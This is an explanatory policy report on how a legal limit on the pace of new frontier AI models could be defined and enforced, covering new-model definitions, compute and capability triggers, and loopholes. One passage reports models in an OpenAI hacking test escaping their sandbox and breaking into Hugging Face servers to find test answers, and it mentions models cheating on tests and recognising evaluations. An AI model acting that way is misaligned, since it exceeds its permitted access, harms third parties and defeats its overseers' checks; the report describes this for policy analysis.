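# How to enforce a maximum rate of new frontier AI models

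## What a limit on the rate of new AI models would restrict

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, replace their best model with a more capable successor every few months. A rate limit is any rule that caps how often or how fast developers may train, use or release successors. It is meant to let people examine one model before the public starts to depend on it, or before its developer uses it to help develop the next one.

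### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run this data through a neural network, adjusting its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) a little after each error until the network has acquired broad knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

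Post-training then turns this base model into something useful. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, chosen data sets. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from bigger pretraining runs alone. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release, so a model can become more capable without a new pretraining run. Lawmakers who want to count model generations therefore have to decide where one ends and the next begins.

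Distillation gives rivals a cheaper route. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so copies much of its ability. This requires an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it helps followers catch up, which matters to any leader that has to wait under the limit.

Before release, the developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities, and often a few outside organisations do too, though they get little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing windows that companies and testers have made public (an AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Under the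 EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Many developers don't disclose their testing windows, so these cases may not be typical.

By then, the developer may already be using the model inside the company. Such use is called internal deployment, and it can begin before any public release. For example, Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) singles out the internal uses that shape later models: AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the systems on which training runs.

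A rule could impose delay at any of these stages:

- Before pretraining, a regulator could withhold permission for a run above a given size. This holds back everything downstream, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
- During training, developers could have to stop at set points and test what they have.
- Before internal deployment, a waiting period (a fixed time that must pass before a developer may put a finished model to a given use) would keep the model away from work on its successor.
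- Before release, a review protects customers and the public, while the developer goes on using the model in-house.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because how a company uses its best models internally today determines which models the public gets later, and when.

### Why the interval became a policy question

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language-model performance, for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Leads are short partly because several companies keep overtaking each other, which would shorten every lead even if none of them worked any faster. The jumps between leaders have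 also become smaller. The seven-week median therefore measures how often a new best model appears, not how quickly any one developer can make one.

The more important reason is that AI models now do much of the work of building AI models. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* states that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts only production code that Anthropic's records can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Automatic code generators, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also has each new model make a small training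 program run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup.

If this continues far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In June, Anthropic said this had not happened yet, mainly because people still chose the goals. Its evidence on the models' judgment is mixed. In 129 research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, the best model proposed a better next step than the human 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

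The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research, because nobody knows how to convert it into a speedup for engineers. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* made this point in October 2025. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the code figures point to a helpful technology and not "a great leap", and that he did not believe the company's talk of a slowdown was genuine. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing days before.

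Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) raises the increase in code to the power of the coding share, so each researcher's output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is slightly lower, at about 2.5, because AI code may be wordier and some of it is barely useful. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which more code does not provide. A rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, reduces the 2.8 to about 1.8 for research as a whole. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

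For a rate limit, the 1.8-fold research speedup matters much more than the 80% figure. If research speed alone set the interval between generations, a developer that used to need six months would now need about 3.3, and the better model might shorten the next interval again. Other steps can still slow development. Anthropic found, for example, that human review of code became a bottleneck once models wrote so much of it, but a company in a race has a strong incentive to remove that bottleneck.

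In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with the usual safeguards off, in a test environment that was supposed to have no open internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a way out, inferred that the answers to their test might be on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems to get them. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A slower schedule alone would not have prevented OpenAI's incident, though better containment might have. But a limit that counts time from release would not have covered one of the models involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.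 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release is "no longer the important barrier", because a smart model with the wrong goals will already do harm in training or internal tests.

Both developments led Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to call for a slower pace. He had also joined more than 1,200 AI company employees in signing "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement that asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dismisses the 2023 proposal for a pause on the ground that models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and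 Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk, so on this argument the benefit of a delay depends on the work people do during it.

### The five parts of a rate limit

A call to slow down is not yet a rule that anyone could enforce. Anthropic's June report notes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A rate limit needs five things:

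- What the rule limits: training, internal deployment, release, or the computing power that goes into research.
- The trigger, meaning the measured fact that brings a model under the rule, such as its training compute or a test score.
- The clock or quantity: a minimum number of days between models, say, or a maximum amount of computing per quarter.
- The checker, who establishes whether the developer complied and needs enough access to find out.
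- The penalty for breaking the rule.

Here is an invented rule with all five. No developer may use a model with more than 10^27 FLOP of training compute for AI research until 60 days after its training ends. A government inspector with access to the company's usage logs checks this, and the company is fined 1% of its annual revenue for each day of early use. Without the trigger, the company could call its new model a minor update. Without the inspector, nobody outside the company would notice early use. If the fine were smaller than the profit from a two-month lead, the company could pay it and use the model early.

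Under a rate limit, capability can keep rising indefinitely, but more slowly. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A pause, by contrast, stops an activity until some date or condition, and a permanent ceiling fixes a level that no model may ever exceed. These categories overlap. A minimum interval of ten years would effectively be a pause, and a ceiling that rises every year is a kind of rate limit.

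A minimum interval between new models also limits only the number of models, not how much each one improves on the last. If a developer has to wait twice as long but makes each improvement twice as large, its average pace stays the same, and its reviewers have to assess a larger change each time.

### A worked example

Suppose a new model arrives every 30 days and one team reviews the models one at a time, taking 45 days for each. In 360 days, 12 models arrive but the team completes only 8 reviews, so 4 models are still waiting. The time from a model's arrival to its results grows from 45 days for the first model to 150 days for the eighth.

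The team can review 8 models every 360 days, so a minimum interval of 45 days between new models stops the backlog from growing but does not reduce it. With an interval of 60 days, only 6 models would arrive every 360 days, and the team would need about two years to clear a backlog of 4.

Hiring a second team would allow 16 reviews in 360 days, enough for all 12 models without limiting developers. This would be hard to do, since testers told Axios that large tests use more and more computing power and that outside groups often have to share a single capped connection to the model. Even with two teams, each review would still take 45 days, and the next model would arrive on day 30, before anyone had the results for the previous one. Money may therefore be enough if the goal is only to review every model, but for the lessons from one model to reach the developers of the next, either the reviews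 have to get faster or the interval between models has to get longer.

The example leaves out several complications. Real reviews overrun, and if models arrive exactly every 45 days, the team has no slack, so each overrun delays every later review. There are also several developers, and if five of them each submitted a model every 45 days, reviewers would receive one every nine days on average. Models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, so a trustworthy review takes longer as models become more capable. The example also assumes that every model passes, but a review only delays releases unless reviewers can block them.

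The example's biggest simplification is its assumption that a waiting model goes unused. Unless the rule covers internal deployment, a developer can use the model throughout the wait to build its successor.

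## When the law counts a model as new

A rule such as "one new model every 60 days" works only if someone can tell a new model from an update to an old one. A definition that is too narrow lets a developer release a much more capable model as an update without waiting, while one that is too broad makes a security fix wait for the next slot. California, New York and the European Union already distinguish new models from updates, but mostly to decide when a developer must produce new paperwork. Under a rate limit, the same wording would determine whether a company can release its best product this month or in two months, so its lawyers would read it much more closely.

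### Which models the laws cover

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier model, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

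The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) originally covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from those if the distillation run cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced both provisions with California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses nearly the same count. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which the developer must then assess and reduce.

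California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to the total compute from all stages of training, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting compute between stages. A model that used 9×10^25 FLOP in pretraining and 2×10^25 in reinforcement learning is covered, although neither stage would reach the threshold alone. But once a model has passed the threshold, every later version built on it has passed too, so the threshold can't show whether version nine is a different model from version eight.

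### Who decides that an update is substantial

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute doesn't define either term. Instead, each frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a report. These companies therefore write their own definitions, which the law then requires them to follow. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the reports, but they don't have to publish a criterion.

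The law requires the report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to outsiders. A developer can produce any number of versions of an in-house model without a report, though large developers do send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

California's officials have little power to tighten this. The Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model every year but can only recommend that the legislature change it, and "substantially modified" is not on the list of terms it must review. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amended act also leaves the decision to developers, but its Department of Financial Services can issue rules "as needed", so the department could probably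 define the term without new legislation.

Under the House bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than the developer, would set the criteria for a "substantial modification" within 180 days of enactment. The bill's own definition is a poor starting point for a rate limit. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is partly circular, because the developer needs to know whether a change calls for an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The definition also concerns deployment rather than training, so it may not cover a company that heavily retrains its model but offers the result through the same app on the same terms. The retrained model might still count as "new", but the bill doesn't define that word.

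### The same model for as long as its developer likes

The EU has the most detailed rules, and they depend on who makes the change. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run. It remains the same model however the original developer changes it afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes the result as "never a new model". The Commission took this approach because developers repeatedly distil, compress and merge models, which makes it hard to say where one ends. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, but it bases its enforcement on them.

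This definition works for the AI Act because the Act's main safety duties don't depend on counting models. The developer has to assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The same definition would be nearly useless in a rate limit, because a developer could keep improving one pretrained model for years without ever producing a second one.

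An outsider who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. Modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure must use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 3×10^26 FLOP, that substitute is about 30 times lower than a third of the actual figure. In practice few modifiers reach the threshold, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as "exceptional circumstances".

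In the EU, a company that spends 10^26 FLOP on further training of its own 2×10^26 FLOP model still has the same model. If a rival downloads the weights and does the same training, the rival has a new model, because it has added 50% to the original training compute. This distinction is defensible for risk assessment, since the original developer can assess its own changes but cannot foresee someone else's. For a rate limit, it is backwards, because the successors that matter most usually come from the company that built the previous model.

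### Three possible definitions

A rate limit could instead use one definition for everyone. The main candidates are a new pretraining run, a set amount of added compute, and a set gain in capability.

A pretraining run is the easiest of these to observe because it is so large and long. But a limit that counted only pretraining runs would push developers to get even more of their gains from post-training. They could also load the old model's weights, continue pretraining for as long as the first run took, and call the result an update. The limit would also count a fresh run at the old scale, even though it may produce a model no better than its predecessor.

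Added compute includes both pretraining and post-training, and developers can estimate it in advance. The EU guidelines already require them to estimate a model's total compute before the large training run starts, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate falls below the threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, and the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. For a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, an increase of a third is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. A developer that reports adding 6×10^25 FLOP may have added 7.8×10^25, a 39% increase, and still be within the allowed error.

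A capability test comes closest to measuring what people worry about, and it applies however the developer achieved the gain. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to measure how far a modification has changed a model's behaviour. Testers can compare the two versions directly, through their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, or rely on proxies such as the compute and data used for the change. Direct comparison is awkward for a rate limit because nobody knows the result until the developer already has the model. The developer has a reason to want the modified model to score low, and models increasingly recognise tests. Someone also has to choose a scale. It isn't clear, for example, whether a rise from 90% to 95% on a test, which halves the errors, is a bigger step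 than a rise from 40% to 50%.

Lawyers have also tried sorting changes by kind. Hacker and Holweg (2025), as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises them, class system prompts, document retrieval and fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial. They class fine-tuning with substantial adjustments and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. For fine-tuning, this mostly restates the question of which changes are substantial. The rule is very strict on reinforcement learning, since a small, routine round would make a model new.

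The most promising option is probably to set limits on both compute and capability, and to count a model as new when it passes either one. This would require more testing and count more harmless updates as new, but a developer would have to stay under both limits to avoid a wait.

### Splitting one upgrade into small steps

Any definition with a minimum size gives developers a reason to stay below it. Suppose a regulator has reviewed a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, and an increase of a third makes a model new. Its developer wants to add 1.2×10^26 FLOP, an increase of 60%, so it divides the work into four stages of 3×10^25 FLOP, each an increase of at most 15%, and releases a version after each stage.

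| Version | Total compute (FLOP) | Increase on the previous version | Increase on the last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed original | 2.0×10^26 | – | – |
| After stage 1 | 2.3×10^26 | 15% | 15% |
| After stage 2 | 2.6×10^26 | 13% | 30% |
| After stage 3 | 2.9×10^26 | 12% | 45% (new model) |
| After stage 4 | 3.2×10^26 | 10% | 10% |

If the rule compares each version with the one before, no stage qualifies and the whole upgrade goes unreviewed. Training compute could grow without limit this way. Ten stages of 30% each would multiply it by almost 14. If the rule instead compares each version with the last reviewed one, the third stage qualifies, and the unreviewed increase can never exceed a third. SB 53 doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should compare with, so a company could choose the previous one.

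After the review at stage 3, the starting point moves up to 2.9×10^26 and the count begins again. The developer can now add about 9.7×10^25 before the next review, compared with 6.7×10^25 the first time. A percentage threshold therefore allows larger unreviewed steps as models grow. A fixed compute threshold would keep the steps the same size, but reviews would become more frequent as developers used more compute.

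The rule's effect also depends on when it applies. If it applies at release, the developer already has the stage 3 model and can use it in-house during the wait. If it applies to training, the developer must stop at about 2.67×10^26, partway through stage 3, and somebody needs access to the training logs to check that it did. Even then, most of the capability gain might have come in stage 2, which is one reason to run a capability test alongside the compute count.

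### Other ways around a definition

The simplest way for a company to evade the limit is to present a new model as an existing one. It can give a successor a minor version number, or replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Neither method works if the rule identifies models by their weights and training records, provided the checker can see them.

Continuous updates are harder to count, because a developer that trains a little every day never produces an obvious new version. A regulator can keep a running total of the compute used, but reviewers still need a fixed version to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan of future changes together with a medical device, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes, and retraining that follows the plan and meets acceptance criteria set in advance needs no new submission. Under a rate limit,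 a regulator could approve a set amount of routine retraining in the same way and require a review for anything beyond it. This would be harder for a general-purpose model than for a device with a narrow purpose, because nobody can write acceptance criteria for everything the model might learn to do.

A developer could use merging to keep a model from counting as new, because combining the weights of two models takes hardly any training. Starting from the reviewed 2×10^26 FLOP model, it could train two separate branches with 6×10^25 FLOP each. Each branch would have 30% more training compute than the original, so neither would be new, but the merged model would contain the training of both. The EU guidelines include the compute behind merged weights in a model's total, which here would be 3.2×10^26 FLOP (counting the shared original once), 60% more than the original. A rate limit could use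 this counting method, but not the guidelines' treatment of the original developer's merged model as still the same model.

A developer can use distillation to produce a model that the law doesn't cover. Suppose it trains a teacher model with 3×10^26 FLOP, keeps the teacher in-house, and trains a small student on the teacher's outputs with 5×10^25 FLOP. The student's own compute is below California's threshold, and the developer can argue that the teacher's compute doesn't count because it trained the student from scratch and didn't modify a preceding model. The teacher needs no transparency report because outsiders never get access to it. The EU guidelines explicitly exclude the compute used to train a teacher, but they count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples that the developer throws away.

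New York's original clause would have covered this student if its training had cost more than $5 million. But the clause applied only to supervised learning in which the student was smaller than its teacher and the teacher was above the full 10^26 threshold. A student the same size as its teacher, or one trained from another student, could have fallen outside it.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses adjusted compute, which is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch, without reusing earlier models. Using this measure would remove the advantage of distillation. However, it is in effect a capability test with the result expressed in FLOP, because someone has to measure how good the model is and then estimate how much compute that performance would have taken.

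Finally, a developer can leave the weights alone and improve what surrounds them, for example by giving the model better search tools, more time to work on each answer, or software that lets many copies work together. None of this adds to the model's training compute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar move under the EU's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, under which a company that substantially modifies a system takes on its provider's duties. The company might steer the model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it made no substantial change, even when the prompts have the same effect as fine-tuning. The "new feature" wording in the U.S. House of Representatives bill might cover some of these improvements. A capability test would detect them only if testers gave the model its new tools, and they would have to repeat the test when the tools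 improved.

### Counting a model's ancestry

A 2023 proposal would have covered both merging and distillation by counting all the compute in a model's ancestry. The developer would add up the compute used for its own training run, for the base model it started from, and for any models that generated its training data, then do the same for each of those models in turn. The count would stop at random starting values or at data that provably existed before September 2021, presumably because little AI-written text was in circulation by then.

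In 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, defined the idea more exactly. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* describe a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model and prepare its data, and a distilled model's total includes the compute used for its teacher. The student in the example above would therefore count as at least 3.5×10^26 FLOP instead of 5×10^25, which would put it above California's threshold.

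Ancestry gives odd results as a test of newness, though. A student always has a higher total than its teacher but is usually weaker, so a cheap copy of a reviewed model would count as an advance. A regulator could exempt students that score no higher than a reviewed teacher, but that again requires a capability test.

Another problem is that developers often don't publish their training compute, so a company that trained on a rival's outputs couldn't calculate its own total. Ordinary web pages also now contain AI-written text, and on a strict reading, a few stray paragraphs would add all the training compute of the model that wrote them to the total. The European Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This exclusion is practical, but a developer could exploit it by publishing a teacher model's outputs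 before training on them.

AI research by AI models may defeat the method. Anthropic's models write most of the code that the company merges, and a different line of code can lead to a different model. By Aguirre's definition, the compute used to make the coding model then counts toward its successor's total, unless a human made a significant change in between. Such changes will become rarer as AI does more of the research. Eventually nearly every model a company has trained would be an ancestor of the next one, and the total would mostly reflect how much computing the company had ever done.

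## Compute or capability as the trigger for a limit

Existing laws mostly use training compute as their trigger, because a regulator can know it before the model exists. The concern, however, is what a model can do, which nobody can measure until there is a model to test. A rate limit could use compute, capability or both, and the choice determines which successor models have to wait.

### What compute reveals before training

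Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and inspectors can verify it afterwards. Universities and small companies never come near a high threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts these among compute's main advantages as a trigger.

The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed in practice and the running time. If a developer uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips together perform 2×10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The developer knows these figures before it starts, and an inspector can check them against chip records and running time. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) describes compute as detectable because hiding such a run would mean hiding tens of thousands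 of chips.

Compute also gives a rough forecast of capability. As training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly, a pattern called a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models. Either way, a regulator who knows only the compute can guess that a successor will be better, but not which new abilities it will have.

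A compute threshold can miss specialised models entirely. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

### The same ability for less compute

If better algorithms and data make training three times as efficient in a year, an ability that required 10^26 FLOP last year now requires about 3.3×10^25. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would then miss new models that have this ability.

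The factor of three is only an illustration, and the real factor is not well known. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates only 2.1. A 2026 post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. That estimate depends on subjective weights, and the median across capability levels is 16.

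| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Cost after one year of an ability that took 10^26 FLOP | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 4.8×10^25 | 2.3×10^25 |
| 3× | Illustration | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 10× | Epoch AI newsletter | 1.0×10^25 | 1.0×10^24 |
| 60× | MIRI | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 |

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, an ability that first requires compute at California's threshold will require only the EU's threshold after one year and a tenth of that after two. Estimates of this rate vary widely because developers rarely publish their training compute, most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend, and there is little public data on post-training.

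A fixed compute threshold mostly leaves out developers behind the frontier. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the leaders will stay above the threshold as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. But a rate limit gives leaders a reason to try to build their next model below the threshold, since that would let them avoid the wait.

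It also matters where the efficiency gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more at larger scale, such as the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If that is right, limiting compute would also limit efficiency gains, and a compute threshold would let less through than the table suggests. I would not rely heavily on this, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. The Epoch AI post also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by changes that depend on scale.

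### Gains that come after pretraining

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that compute thresholds rely on progress coming from larger pretraining runs. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest capability developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone with the available data, chips and energy. If the leading developers get stuck there, more companies catch up, and further progress comes from reasoning methods that a count of pretraining compute doesn't measure. Regulators then lose their short list of companies to watch and their forecast of what the next model will do.

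Caputo was writing in January 2025, amid press reports that the leading companies were disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs. Later evidence supports the concern about thresholds better than the idea of a hard ceiling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scores about 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, so the gap equals two years of progress at that pace. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

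Developers can also have a model use more compute on each answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for training with about 100 times less. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts.

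A thousandfold increase in computing per answer is too expensive for most customers, but a developer might well pay for it to solve a few hard research problems. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses need that much computing, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long computation. Nearly every new frontier model has had such training, so in practice the threshold would be 10^24 for everyone.

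Reinforcement learning makes compute harder to detect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the chips need to exchange updates less often than in pretraining, so a developer can spread the work over several sites. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability. The Epoch AI post describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

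### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A capability trigger avoids these problems, but it needs a scale. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number.

Different models have taken different tests, so an average would be misleading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from educational testing, which compares students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

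score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, meaning how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer fits all three quantities at once for every model and benchmark. It uses only the test scores, with no assumption about compute or release date.

For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so when a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement raises the expected score from 25% to 72%.

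Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary zero point and unit size, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete in METR's tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

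The index doesn't seem to depend much on which tests go into it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a separate index from different benchmarks, and the two had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. That is good evidence that both measure something real, but it doesn't show that they measure how dangerous a model is.

### A cap of seven points a year

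A rule might limit the rise in the best score to 7 points a year, half the recent pace. With a starting score of 166 in September 2026, the cap would be 173 a year later, compared with about 180 on the current trend.

The rule has to specify whose score it starts from. If it starts from the industry's best score, every company may build up to 173, and any of them could use the whole year's allowance in a single release. If it starts from each company's own best score, some companies would be held behind. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156 in August, so xAI could reach only 163 and would still be behind today's leader a year later. Because the lead changes hands so often, which company benefited from this second version would depend on the month the rule began.

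The yearly allowance of seven points is also close to the measurement error. Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is 6.4 points wide. If the regulator uses the central estimate, measurement error alone can hold a developer back. If it uses the lower end of the interval, some models that are over the cap will pass. Errors may partly cancel when two models are scored on the same tests, so the regulator should require the same tests and calculate an interval for the difference in scores.

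Changes of pace are even harder to measure. The report published with Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to *Overview*, a summary of that report, progress on this measure had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analyst put the bend in the trend line. A rule that took effect when progress doubled in speed could therefore have applied or not, depending on that choice.

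Tests also can't distinguish well between models that score near 0% or 100%, because a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so that test can't measure any further improvement. OpenAI has since built a new version from more recent flaws. As models improve, a regulator would need a steady supply of harder tests, which are difficult to get right. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% or more.

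New tests and models also shift the scores of old models slightly, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. A company could be under the cap in March and over it in April without changing anything. A law would have to name a fixed version of the index and say when to replace it.

A single score can also obscure differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering, and highly specialised models can get low scores overall. If a limit is meant to slow the automation of AI research, a developer could improve a model's ability to do that research while letting its other abilities stagnate. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and hacking would help show such differences. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests a measure like the ECI that concentrates on risky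 capabilities such as automating AI research. The results would mainly be used to adjust other limits, which demands less of the measure than making each model's legality depend on a point or two in its score.

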